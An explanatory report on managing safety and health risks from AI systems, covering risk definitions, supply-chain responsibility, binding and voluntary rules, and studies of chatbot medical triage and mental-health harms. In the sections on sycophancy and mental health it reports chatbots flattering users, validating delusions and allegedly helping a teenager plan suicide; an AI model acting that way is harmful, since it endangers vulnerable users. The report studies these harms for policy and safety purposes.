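# Principles and binding rules for managing safety and health risks from AI systems

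## What counts as a safety or health risk, who is responsible and what makes a rule binding

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are computer systems that infer from their input how to produce predictions, recommendations, content or decisions. Some outputs, such as a wrong dose in a medical note or a decision to drive into a closed road, can injure people or damage their health. Managing these risks means working out how a system could hurt someone, deciding how much risk is acceptable, building and testing safeguards, monitoring the system in use, and taking responsibility for any harm. Engineers managed the risks of lifts and aircraft this way long before AI, and most of the vocabulary used for AI risks comes from them.

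Texts on how companies should manage safety and health risks from AI range from one-line principles to statutes with fines. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reviewed the evidence on the most capable general-purpose AI systems in the *International AI Safety Report* and found that most risk management initiatives were voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to make some practices legally required.

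Four systems make the problem concrete:

- A general chatbot that people ask about symptoms. Someone describes chest pain and the chatbot recommends rest and an appointment next week. Advice to seek less urgent care than the patient needs is called under-triage.
- A companion chatbot, meaning one that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, in the hands of a teenager. The danger can build over months without any single reply looking alarming.
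- A driverless taxi. The injury is sudden and physical, and it may fall on a cyclist who never chose to use the service.
- An algorithm that allocates warehouse shifts. It can pile late finishes and early starts onto the same people until they hurt their backs or stop sleeping. Excessive workload is a psychosocial hazard, a feature of work that can damage mental or physical health.

### Hazard, harm and risk

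The standard definitions come from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide by the two main international standards bodies for people who draft safety standards. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. Risk combines the probability that harm occurs with its severity, and residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, defines risk in nearly the same words (European Commission, *Article 3*).

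When the chatbot tells someone with a heart attack to rest, the hazard is the wrong recommendation and the harm is the damage to the heart. The guide divides the probability of harm into three parts: how many people encounter the hazard, how often the dangerous event happens, and how far people can still avoid or limit the harm. As an invented example, suppose 10,000 people with urgent symptoms consult a chatbot each day, it tells 2% of them to wait, and half of those do. Then 100 people a day delay urgent care. A better model lowers the 2%, and a prominent emergency number might lower the share who follow that advice. A developer that publishes only an error rate has measured one part of the probability and left out the severity of the harm.

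ISO and IEC define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, so a safe system can still carry some risk. What is tolerable depends on the current values of society. ISO and IEC also ask designers to plan for uses the supplier did not intend if those uses result from readily predictable behaviour, including that of children. For example, people will predictably ask a chatbot for medical advice even if its terms of service prohibit it, so designers still need to account for that hazard.

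The word "hazard" has different meanings in different texts. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, an OECD paper (Perset and Aranda, 2024), defines an "AI incident" as an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to actual harm, and an "AI hazard" as an event in which it could plausibly do so. A near miss by a driverless taxi is therefore a hazard in the OECD's sense. In the engineers' sense, the hazard is whatever could cause the crash, such as software that misreads a road closure, and it exists before the near miss.

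These definitions took longer to cover mental harm clearly. The 1999 edition of the ISO/IEC guide referred to "physical injury or damage to the health of people", wording that survives in Electropedia's *harm* (2013), an entry in the IEC's online dictionary. The 2014 edition dropped "physical". Perset and Aranda explicitly list psychological harm under health, though the word arguably always covered the mind. The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) also counts damage to psychological health as personal injury if it is medically recognised and certified, affects the person's general state of health and could require treatment. Bloomberg Law's *EU's New Rules Clarify AI Liability for Consumer Damages* gives the example of a chatbot that induces a user to self-harm. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, according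 to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*.

The change matters because any harm a companion chatbot does comes through conversation, and a definition limited to physical injury would cover almost none of it. The EU's wording still sets a threshold. A teenager who is upset for an evening has probably not suffered an injury as the directive defines it, but one who develops diagnosed depression may have.

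### Bias, privacy and money

AI systems can also wrong people by discriminating against them, leaking their private information or costing them money, but the law mostly treats these harms separately from safety and health risks. Article 1 of the EU's AI Act lists health, safety and fundamental rights as separate things to protect. Perset and Aranda put injury, violations of rights and financial loss in three different categories, with financial loss under property. Under the liability directive, discrimination, privacy infringements and pure economic loss do not by themselves give anyone a claim, although other laws may.

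These categories overlap, because a wrong of one kind can cause a harm of another. If a skin-cancer detector misses more tumours on dark skin, the bias is a hazard and the untreated cancer is the harm. If the warehouse algorithm gives someone too few shifts, the direct loss is wages, but too many shifts may harm their health. A case belongs to safety and health if it leaves somebody physically or mentally worse off, even if it also belongs to another category.

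### Who can see a fault and who can fix it

Hospitals rarely build the AI they use. For example, OpenAI developed the speech-recognition model Whisper, and Nabla, a health technology company, used it to build a product that listens to consultations and drafts the doctor's notes. Hospitals then used the product during visits with patients. By October 2024, more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems were using a Whisper-based tool, according to Fortune (2024). Nabla estimated that its product had been used in about 7 million medical visits, according to ABC News' *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things*.

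In this chain, OpenAI is the developer of the model and Nabla of the product (EU law says "provider"). The hospital is the deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) instead uses "deployer" for a company in Nabla's position and "user" for the hospital. Readers of both British and EU texts therefore have to check which meaning of "deployer" is intended.

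OpenAI's transcription model, Whisper, sometimes invented text, including the name of a nonexistent drug, "hyperactivated antibiotics", in one transcription. Software developers told reporters that such fabrications tend to occur during pauses, background sounds or music. OpenAI is best placed to find this fault, by running the model on many recordings, and to retrain the model, but it cannot easily tell when a particular hospital has started relying on the output.

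Nabla's tool also erased the original audio, for what the company called "data safety reasons", so a doctor who doubted a line in the note could not play the recording back. Nabla, not OpenAI, made that choice and could have reversed it. A hospital could only press Nabla for a change or buy another tool.

Nabla required clinicians to edit and approve each note, but whether a doctor reads the note or just clicks through it depends largely on how many patients the hospital books into a morning. The hospital can see and change that schedule, while the two companies upstream can do neither. The patient may be the only other person who remembers the conversation, but can correct the note only by complaining.

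Reed and colleagues describe the same pattern for AI supply chains in general. Developers know their models' limits but not how the models will eventually be used, while downstream organisations know the use but may never hear about the limits. Sometimes upstream companies withhold what they know for reasons of commercial confidentiality. In other cases a company does not realise it has created a risk, or the risk arises only when two companies' components are combined. For example, *Position is Power* (2025) points out that each organisation in the chain can add its own system prompt (standing instructions that steer a chatbot) but can see only the one it added. Product companies cannot always investigate the risks themselves, either. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) describes downstream developers who have limited access to an upstream model and cannot probe it as they would one built in-house.

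More warnings from companies may not be enough to reduce risk, because people may not follow them. For this reason, ISO and IEC rank information for users last among ways to reduce risk, behind safer design and protective devices. OpenAI, for example, advised against using Whisper in "decision-making contexts", but health systems adopted tools built on it anyway. Errors in AI-written notes continued after Whisper's bad press. In August 2026 the patient watchdog Healthwatch England found AI scribes getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* that 27 such products were in use and none was covered by medical-device regulation.

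Real AI supply chains have more than four links. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) identified about 9,700 organisations from more than 13,000 public documents, and their map leaves out private deals. They warn that responsibility becomes fragmented when so many parties produce a system together.

The proposed remedies mostly tie responsibility to control. Reed and colleagues would keep the hospital, as the regulated organisation, primarily responsible, but give upstream companies duties according to each one's contribution, knowledge and power to prevent harm. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) similarly argues that liability can follow whoever controls the layer that failed, and that naming a downstream company as the system's owner does not by itself shift responsibility for layers that company cannot control. Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems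 join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, reports that an American Medical Association brief gives physicians, AI developers and healthcare organisations distinct responsibilities. The brief is a professional body's position, though, so a hospital breaks no law by ignoring it.

### From principles to statutes

How much a text matters depends on who wrote it, whom it binds and what happens to someone who ignores it.

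| Instrument | Who writes it | Whom it binds | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principle | Governments acting together, professional bodies, companies | Nobody, unless a law gives it force | Criticism |
| Voluntary commitment | The company that makes it | That company, by its own word | Damage to its reputation |
| Technical standard | Expert committees of standards bodies | Whoever adopts it, or must follow it under a contract or law | Loss of a certificate or contract; a legal penalty only if a law requires the standard |
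| Regulator's guidance | The agency that enforces a law | Usually nobody directly | No penalty for the departure itself, but the agency may treat it as a sign that the company broke the underlying law |
| Statute | A legislature | Whoever the statute names | Fines, orders to withdraw a product, sometimes prosecution |
| Treaty | States, by negotiation | The states that ratify it | Pressure or proceedings between states; companies feel it through national law |
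| Liability after the fact | Legislatures and courts | Whoever the law holds answerable for an injury | Compensation for the injured person |

Non-binding texts are still useful. K4DD's *Shaping the Future of AI* (2025), from a British research programme, makes the usual case for them: governments can adopt them faster and adapt them more easily, and more parties join because a breach carries no built-in penalty. For that same reason, the number of signatories is weak evidence that anyone behaves differently. Company commitments raise the same problem. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that in 2025 published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of their most advanced models, but the count doesn't show how closely the companies follow them.

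An instrument can also become more binding without a change to its text. ISO and IEC are non-governmental and their standards are voluntary, but a hospital can require a standard in a purchasing contract, and a manufacturer can use a product standard to show that it complies with regulation. Customers and regulators may therefore expect a company to follow some standards that are formally voluntary.

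### How precise a text is and how binding it is

Whether a provision is vague or precise is a separate question from whether it is voluntary or binding. People often confuse the two by talking as if principles were vague and voluntary while rules were precise and binding.

The classic analysis of precision is *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), by the legal economist Louis Kaplow. It distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is set. A rule's content is set before anyone acts, as in "do not exceed 30 miles an hour". A standard's content is set afterwards, as when a court or regulator decides whether someone drove at a reasonable speed. (The technical standards of ISO and IEC are standards in a different sense, and are often very precise.) Kaplow's *General Characteristics of Rules* (2012) separates this question of timing from the level of detail, since a rule can be simple and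 a standard can be applied in fine detail. In practice, a text whose content is settled in advance gives people more guidance, and in this sense a rule is more precise than a principle.

Kaplow's argument is about costs. Rules usually cost more to create, because somebody has to work out the answer beforehand. Standards usually cost more to use, because everyone who wants to comply, and every judge, has to work it out again. Write R and S for the costs of creating the rule and the standard, and r and s for the cost of applying each once. The rule is cheaper overall once the number of applications, n, is large enough:

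n > (R − S) / (s − r)

If a precise rule costs an extra £1 million to write and saves £100 each time someone applies it, it pays for itself after 10,000 uses. A popular chatbot could have that many conversations about symptoms very quickly. For a hazard that arises twice a year, a general standard may cost less overall. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to comply with the law when they can find out cheaply what it requires, which favours precise rules for small companies without lawyers.

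The calculation leaves out how poorly a rule can fit the cases it is meant to cover. Suppose a rule requires companion chatbots to show a crisis line whenever a message contains the word "suicide". It would catch a pupil's essay on *Romeo and Juliet* but miss a teenager who writes that everyone will be better off soon. Where the technology changes every few months, somebody also has to pay R repeatedly.

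Whether a text is general or precise does not determine whether it is binding. The OECD's principle of "robustness, security and safety" is general and voluntary. A technical standard with exact test methods is precise, but voluntary until a contract or law requires it. A speed limit is precise and binds a driverless taxi as it does any other car. People tend to forget that a general duty can also have full legal force. British employers must protect their workers' health so far as is reasonably practicable, under a 1974 statute that does not mention algorithms. That duty can already apply to a warehouse whose scheduling software exhausts its staff, so its managers would be unwise to wait for a rule about AI.

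## Finding out how AI systems harm people

To reduce a risk, a company or regulator first has to know what harm occurs and roughly how often. This is comparatively easy for driverless cars, because a crash leaves physical evidence and the operator knows how many miles its cars have driven. Harm from chatbots is much harder to detect, because the conversation is private, any injury happens elsewhere and perhaps weeks later, and the injured person may never mention the chatbot to a doctor.

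Illingworth (2026), in *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*, retells a case of harm that came to light. A 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet consulted ChatGPT and read that bromide could replace it. He ate sodium bromide instead of table salt for three months. He arrived at an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, began to hallucinate, and spent three weeks in hospital. His bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per litre; the normal maximum is 7.3. When Illingworth put the man's question to four chatbots in 2026, none repeated the mistake.

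The case shows that such an injury can happen, but not how often. A wrong answer injures someone only if they act on it and are worse off as a result. Researchers mostly study the answers, by giving chatbots written cases and comparing the replies with doctors' judgements. A few have studied what people do with the answers, but hardly any have followed users long enough to learn whether their health suffered.

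### What people do with medical advice

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) reports a randomised experiment that provides the best evidence on what people do with AI systems' medical answers. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden and severe headache, and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to use either one of three large language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home, which for most meant a search engine or their own knowledge.

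When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%. People who consulted the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. They chose the right action about as often as the control group, whose odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher.

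The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 of them the user's first message left out important symptoms. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in about 66% to 73% of conversations, so many users were shown a right answer but did not report it. Right answers were hard to pick out because only about a third of the conditions the models suggested were correct. The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two people described nearly the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

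Two common, inexpensive tests would have missed this problem. Bean and colleagues gave the models medical exam questions on the same conditions, and the models sometimes scored above 80% where people using them scored below 20%. They also replaced the human participants with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients did better than the real people, and their results barely predicted which scenarios real people would get wrong. A developer that tests only with exam questions and simulated users could therefore release a product that works poorly for real users.

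The researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to current chatbots. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether users will benefit. The participants were also role-playing, and somebody in real pain might describe it more fully, or might panic and leave out more.

Other groups of users can do much better. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, students with a model chose the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for students without one. Medical students probably know which details to type in and which suggestions to doubt. Repeating the Bean experiment with current models and ordinary people would be more informative than another exam benchmark.

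### How often chatbots miss emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. By late February, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) had published an independent test of it, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They wrote 30 clinical scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood test results. Each of these 60 vignettes (short written cases) had 16 variations, which changed the patient's race and sex, whether a friend or relative played the symptoms down, and whether the patient faced an obstacle such as lack of insurance. This produced 960 responses. Three physicians had decided how urgent each case was, on a scale from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department immediately.

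ChatGPT Health advised the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, instead of seeking emergency care, in 52% of the emergencies. It also recommended too much care in 65% of the cases that people could have managed at home.

The 52% figure comes from only 64 responses, 33 of which missed the emergency. The responses were to four vignettes covering two conditions, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. ChatGPT Health missed no emergencies in 128 responses to a supplementary set of textbook cases, which included stroke and severe allergic reaction. Its misses seem to occur in emergencies where the patient still looks fairly well but is getting worse. In one asthma case, the output mentioned an early sign of failing breathing but discounted it, partly because the patient could still speak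 in full sentences.

Reassurance from friends or family raised the share of shifted recommendations in borderline cases from 3.3% to 13.3%, though nearly all of these stayed within what the physicians considered acceptable. Ramaswamy and colleagues found no significant effect of race or sex, but their sample was too small to rule one out.

The results on suicide are arguably more worrying than the 52%, because they depend less on a debatable judgement of urgency. ChatGPT Health's banner linking users to a crisis line appeared in only 4 of 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts. It appeared more reliably for a patient who had not thought of a method than for patients who had. For one patient with a method in mind, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message described only symptoms, and in none of the 16 when it also included normal blood results. Normal blood results don't make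 a suicidal person safer, so this looks like a faulty trigger rather than a difficult clinical judgement. A developer would find the fault only by testing many versions of the same message.

OpenAI has said that ChatGPT Health "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment" (Healthcare Brew, 2026). Ramaswamy and colleagues reply that people use such tools to decide how urgently they need care, regardless of the disclaimer. ISO and IEC's rule about planning for predictable use supports their argument.

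A sharper criticism is that the test was unlike a normal conversation, because Ramaswamy and colleagues required the chatbot to answer with one of four letters and forbade it to ask questions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, put the same 60 vignettes to six general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. On the four emergency vignettes, these models under-triaged 17% of the time with the original prompt. The rate was 50% when the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's words and let the models reply in prose, and 21% with the same patient wording and a one-letter answer.

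Every "miss" in prose was a recommendation to see a doctor the same day, which the graders had to score as "within 24 to 48 hours". For ketoacidosis, a typical answer was to check glucose and ketones now, be seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not check them. It is debatable whether this counts as a failure. A physician who audited a small sample of the answers rated most as safe and did not agree that the asthma case was a clear emergency.

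Format can also have the opposite effect. On an asthma case that Fraile Navarro and colleagues wrote themselves, GPT-5.2 chose the letter for emergency care in 4 of 25 runs but recommended emergency care in all 25 when it answered in prose. An earlier version of their paper argued that natural conversation improves the models' performance, but they withdrew that general claim after the fuller replication.

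Given this critique, the 52% is a poor estimate of how often people get dangerous advice. But the critique does not show that ChatGPT Health is safe, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test that product in their region. OpenAI can also change the product at any time, and Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) notes that the original test assessed it at a single point in time.

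Other teams have tested different models and illnesses. Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) used 112 psychiatric cases in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* covers respiratory questions, and *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* compares 22 ChatGPT models on 45 cases.

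| Test | Chatbots | Urgent cases | Share under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramaswamy and colleagues | ChatGPT Health | 4 vignettes, 64 responses | 52% |
| Fraile Navarro and colleagues | 6 general models | The same 4 vignettes | 17%, 21% or 50%, depending on format |
| Weilnhammer and colleagues | 15 general chatbots | 28 psychiatric emergencies, 415 responses | 5.5% |
| *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* | ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Grok 4.1 | 50 high-risk responses per chatbot | 8%, 16% and 22% |
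| *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* | 22 ChatGPT models | 2 emergencies, 20 trials per model | 0%, except 10% and 15% for the two modes of GPT-5 |

These percentages come from different cases, so they cannot show which chatbot is safest. They suggest that recent models do not typically miss half of all emergencies, and that newer models are not automatically safer. GPT-5 was the only one of the 22 ChatGPT models to miss either emergency.

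The low psychiatric figure also calls for caution, because each message to the chatbot ran to about 560 words and contained every relevant fact, and few people in a crisis write like that. When a chatbot missed an emergency, its explanation often described how badly the person was deteriorating but noted that they were not actively suicidal. The chatbots reported high confidence in all 23 misses, so nobody could have spotted the errors from their stated confidence.

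Caution could also cause harm. In 97% of their errors, the chatbots recommended care that was too urgent. At the scale of a popular chatbot, that could crowd emergency departments with people who don't need emergency care.

A good reply must do more than recognise that a case is urgent. *Large language models for late-life depression* tested chatbots on cases of depression in older people. ChatGPT gave a complete crisis response in 40% of 30 responses, Gemini in 27% and the Chinese chatbot Doubao in 13%.

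### What real conversations contain

All of these tests use invented patients. For *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) instead paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their full ChatGPT histories, which contained 15,555 conversations about health. Gemini 3.1 Pro, another company's model, judged the replies and rated roughly one conversation in five as high-risk. Common problems included unsafe advice on doses and missing warnings.

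The judge then rated the same replies again with a summary of what each user had revealed in earlier conversations. The share rated high-risk rose by 13 to 17 percentage points. Advice on fasting, for example, may be harmless for most adults but dangerous for someone who mentioned an ulcer last month. A test of single messages can't detect this kind of hazard.

The high-risk share also rose with each generation from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, and fell with GPT-5.2 in India and Nigeria. People may bring harder questions to newer models, so the rise does not prove that the models got worse.

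Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's one-in-five figure is based on the worst reply in each conversation, and no clinician checked the ratings. It is not a rate of injury, because nobody knows what the users did next. The chat histories came from crowd workers willing to sell them, who may differ from other users. Still, the study is one of the few that looked at what chatbots wrote to actual people.

### How a flattering chatbot could feed a delusion

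A wrong dose is usually a single bad answer, but the mental health risk that most worries psychiatrists can build up over thousands of messages. The main factor is sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to agree with users and flatter them.

*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) traces sycophancy partly to training. Developers ask people to rate a model's answers, then adjust the model to produce more of the kind they rate highly. People tend to like answers that confirm what they already think, so the model learns to give them.

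Suppose someone begins to suspect that their colleagues are plotting against them, and tells a chatbot. The chatbot treats the suspicion as reasonable and suggests what the plot might involve. The person takes this as confirmation from a well-informed outsider, and comes back more certain and with more supposed evidence. The whole exchange then shapes the chatbot's next reply. A friend would probably object at some point or need to rest, but the chatbot is always available, and the person may start to prefer it to the friend. Dohnány and colleagues compare the result to *folie à deux*, the psychiatric term for two people who share and reinforce the same delusion.

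Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, add that chatbots sometimes invent facts, which can give a delusion convincing details. They also say that loneliness and lack of sleep make a delusional spiral more likely. "AI psychosis" is not a recognised diagnosis. Most reported cases involve delusions, and far fewer involve the hallucinations or disordered thinking common in other psychoses.

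The illness may also cause the chatbot use. Somebody who is becoming manic may sleep little, have grand ideas and talk to a chatbot all night because they are already ill. Olisaeloka and colleagues consider this explanation equally plausible. Both explanations could be true, since the illness could lead to the chatbot use, which could then make the illness worse.

Researchers have tested parts of this account. Olisaeloka and colleagues cite a study in *Science* that found popular models validated users 50% more than other people did. Dohnány and colleagues simulated 300 conversations in which one copy of GPT-4o-mini played a user with varying levels of paranoia and another played the chatbot. Paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. The simulation shows that a chatbot can become more paranoid when its partner is paranoid, but because no humans took part, it doesn't show whether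 a real person would be persuaded.

OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards are less reliable in long conversations, as Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues (2026) note in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*. In OpenAI's own test of conversations about suicide and self-harm, the August 2025 version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable responses as conversations got longer, while the October version stayed more stable. So developers can reduce this weakness once they measure it. Most safety tests stop after five exchanges or fewer, but the spirals that clinicians describe often last for hundreds.

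### Evidence on delusions, suicide and dependence

Some disturbing evidence comes from individual cases. Morrin and colleagues describe a 16-year-old in California who died by suicide in April 2025, after months of conversation with ChatGPT and more than 3,000 messages about his mental health and suicidal thoughts. The chatbot allegedly gave him instructions and offered to help write a suicide note. In August 2025, a 56-year-old man killed his mother and himself. In conversations he had shared online, ChatGPT appeared several times to support his belief that his mother had poisoned him. Some of these accounts come from lawsuits or the press, so they partly reflect one side's allegations.

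Olisaeloka and colleagues describe a case that clinicians documented more closely. A 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother, and her chat logs show the chatbot reassuring her that she was not crazy. Chat logs are better evidence than memory because they show which idea appeared first and how the chatbot responded. But she had also been sleeping badly and taking prescribed stimulants, either of which can contribute to psychosis, and the logs can't show what would have happened without the chatbot.

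*The Parallel Consultation* (Kahlon, Wallace and colleagues, 2026) cites a review that collected 26 apparent cases of psychosis linked to heavy chatbot use. The paper stresses that such a collection can't show how common the problem is or what caused it. Journalists and doctors tend to write up striking cases, not those of users whose odd ideas faded after a week.

Patient records avoid some of this selection, because staff wrote the notes for other reasons. Olisaeloka and colleagues report that a Danish team searched psychiatric notes and found 38 patients whose chatbot use seemed to have harmful consequences, most often delusions, suicidality or self-harm. The true number could be higher, because staff can only record chatbot use they hear about. All 38 were already psychiatric patients, so the study provides little evidence about people who were well when they started using chatbots.

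Surveys reach far more people. According to Kahlon and colleagues, 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 said in November 2025 that they had used a chatbot for mental health advice. Nearly 92% of those users found the advice helpful, and 63% had told nobody about it. The survey's researchers warned that chatbots' flattery may partly explain the high ratings. In a separate survey of 20,847 American adults, those who used AI more often had a roughly 30% higher risk of moderate depression. A survey taken at one moment cannot show whether AI use contributes to depression or depressed people use more AI.

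The evidence on emotional dependence has a similar weakness. Dohnány and colleagues cite two studies by OpenAI and MIT in which heavy users were lonelier, more isolated and more emotionally dependent on the chatbot, with the most isolated participants driving the result. One was a four-week randomised trial with 981 people, in which the researchers randomised whether people used text or voice and what they talked about. Participants chose how long they talked, so the link between heavy use and loneliness is only a correlation.

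Trials can also measure benefit. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz and colleagues, 2025) tested Therabot, a chatbot that researchers built for therapy, on 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Half used Therabot for four weeks and the rest went on a waiting list. The Therabot group's symptoms improved more. This is the best evidence that a chatbot can help people who are unwell, but Therabot is a specialised product and staff reviewed its conversations for safety, so the result should not be assumed to hold for companion apps. The trial also compared Therabot only with a waiting list, which is easier to outperform than another treatment.

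The evidence that general chatbots benefit people comes mostly from users' own reports. Dohnány and colleagues note that some users told researchers they felt happier or less suicidal. Kahlon and colleagues describe 19 interviews in which users were positive overall, but some experienced the chatbot's safety messages as a rejection when they were at their lowest. Benefits of this kind are easy to overlook because a suicide that a chatbot helped prevent produces no case report.

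### Why nobody knows the rate

Calculating a rate of harm requires the number of people harmed and the number of users. Case reports cover only some of the people harmed and don't include the number of users. Chatbot companies can count their users and search their conversations, but a conversation is a poor guide to a person's condition. Morrin and colleagues point out that two people in very different states of mind can write similar things, and that the patients at highest risk sometimes say the least. Someone can also lose sleep and withdraw from friends without typing anything that a filter would flag.

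The best-known company figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimated that in a given week about 0.15% of users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. About 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI cautioned that because such conversations are so rare, small changes in the method can change the numbers considerably.

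Applied to a round billion users, the first figure gives:

1,000,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,500,000 people a week

The figure of 1.5 million is a good reason to design chatbots with these users in mind, but it does not show that chatbots made them suicidal. Some of them may not be in danger. If the software that searches the conversations wrongly flagged one in 2,000 harmless users, about 500,000 of the 1.5 million would be false alarms. The software would also miss everyone who gave no explicit sign.

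Even a perfect count of 1.5 million chatbot users making suicidal plans in a week would not show whether chatbots had affected that number. That would take a comparison with a billion similar people without chatbots. If 0.15% of them would also have been making suicidal plans that week, chatbots may have made no difference overall. If the share would have been 0.13%, the chatbot users include 200,000 extra people in crisis, but perhaps only because people in distress are more likely to use a chatbot. If it would have been 0.17%, chatbots may be preventing crises. Chatbots could also prevent some crises and cause others, and an average would hide both effects.

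To improve the evidence, Morrin and colleagues want clinicians to report suspected cases in a standard way, and patients to donate their chatbot transcripts and let researchers link them to hospital records. They also suggest supervised experiments that compare versions of the same chatbot with different settings, such as more or less flattery. Randomly assigning people to these versions would address the problem that people who are already ill seek chatbots out. However, linking private conversations to medical records requires consent and strict security, and the people who are most unwell may be the least likely to agree.

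Companies keep replacing the models that researchers have just finished testing. Governments therefore face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench measures that do not work and waiting may leave people exposed. The dilemma is milder for some hazards than for others. For example, companies don't need to know how many suicides chatbots cause to fix a crisis banner that disappears when a user mentions normal blood tests.

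## What governments and international bodies ask for in their principles

Governments wrote many of their AI principles before anyone had measured how often chatbots miss emergencies. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) predates ChatGPT by more than three years. UNESCO, the World Health Organization (WHO), the G7, Britain and China have since published their own texts. These governments and organizations ask for much the same things on safety and health. None of the texts gives anyone the power to fine a company, and they differ mostly in whom they address and who checks whether they are followed.

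### The OECD's "unreasonable" risks

The OECD is an organisation of 38 mostly rich countries. It can adopt Decisions, which bind its members, but for AI it chose a Recommendation, which governments are only expected to do their best to follow. The Recommendation's five principles cover well-being, human rights, transparency, safety and accountability, and apply both to governments and to everyone who builds or runs AI systems.

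Under the safety principle, AI systems should not pose "unreasonable safety and/or security risks" in normal use, foreseeable use or misuse, or other adverse conditions. Because the principle covers foreseeable use, as the ISO and IEC guide does, a disclaimer does not exempt the symptom chatbot.

In 2024 the OECD added that people should be able to override, repair or safely retire a system that risks causing undue harm. Companies should also explain what their systems can and cannot do, tell people when they are dealing with AI, and give anyone harmed by an output enough information to challenge it. Companies should keep records that let someone trace a fault, which Nabla's note-taking tool arguably did not allow because it erased its recordings.

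The OECD leaves the definition of an unreasonable risk to national law. *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)*, the OECD's commentary, explains that existing laws, such as those on consumer protection, already identify such risks, and that governments must work out how far those laws apply to AI. A developer therefore learns little from the word "unreasonable" in a country that has never decided how many emergencies a chatbot may miss.

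An OECD committee must report on governments' implementation of the principles within five years of the 2024 revision and at least every ten years after that. Its first report concluded that governments were implementing the principles and that they remained "fully relevant". This is weak evidence that the principles work, because the same committee had proposed them. The committee assessed national policies, and no part of the process involves testing a product.

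### UNESCO and the World Health Organization

The 2021 *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* applies to all 194 member states of UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency. Its first principle is "proportionality and do no harm". UNESCO's *Ten core principles in a human-rights centred approach* states that the use of AI must not go beyond what is necessary for a legitimate aim, and that risk assessment should help prevent harm.

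UNESCO's principles cover whether to use AI at all, which the other texts mostly leave out. A warehouse whose scheduling algorithm exhausts people could perhaps replace it with a fixed rota and a limit on consecutive late shifts. Under UNESCO's principles, its managers should first ask whether they need the algorithm, whereas under the OECD's they would look for ways to make it safer.

UNESCO is also unusually direct about health, asking member states to regulate AI systems for health, and mental health in particular, so that they are safe, effective and medically proven, with attention to children and young people. A companion chatbot that teenagers use for emotional support would have difficulty meeting these requirements. But its developer could argue that it sells companionship and entertainment, not health care, and UNESCO leaves each government to decide whether to accept that argument.

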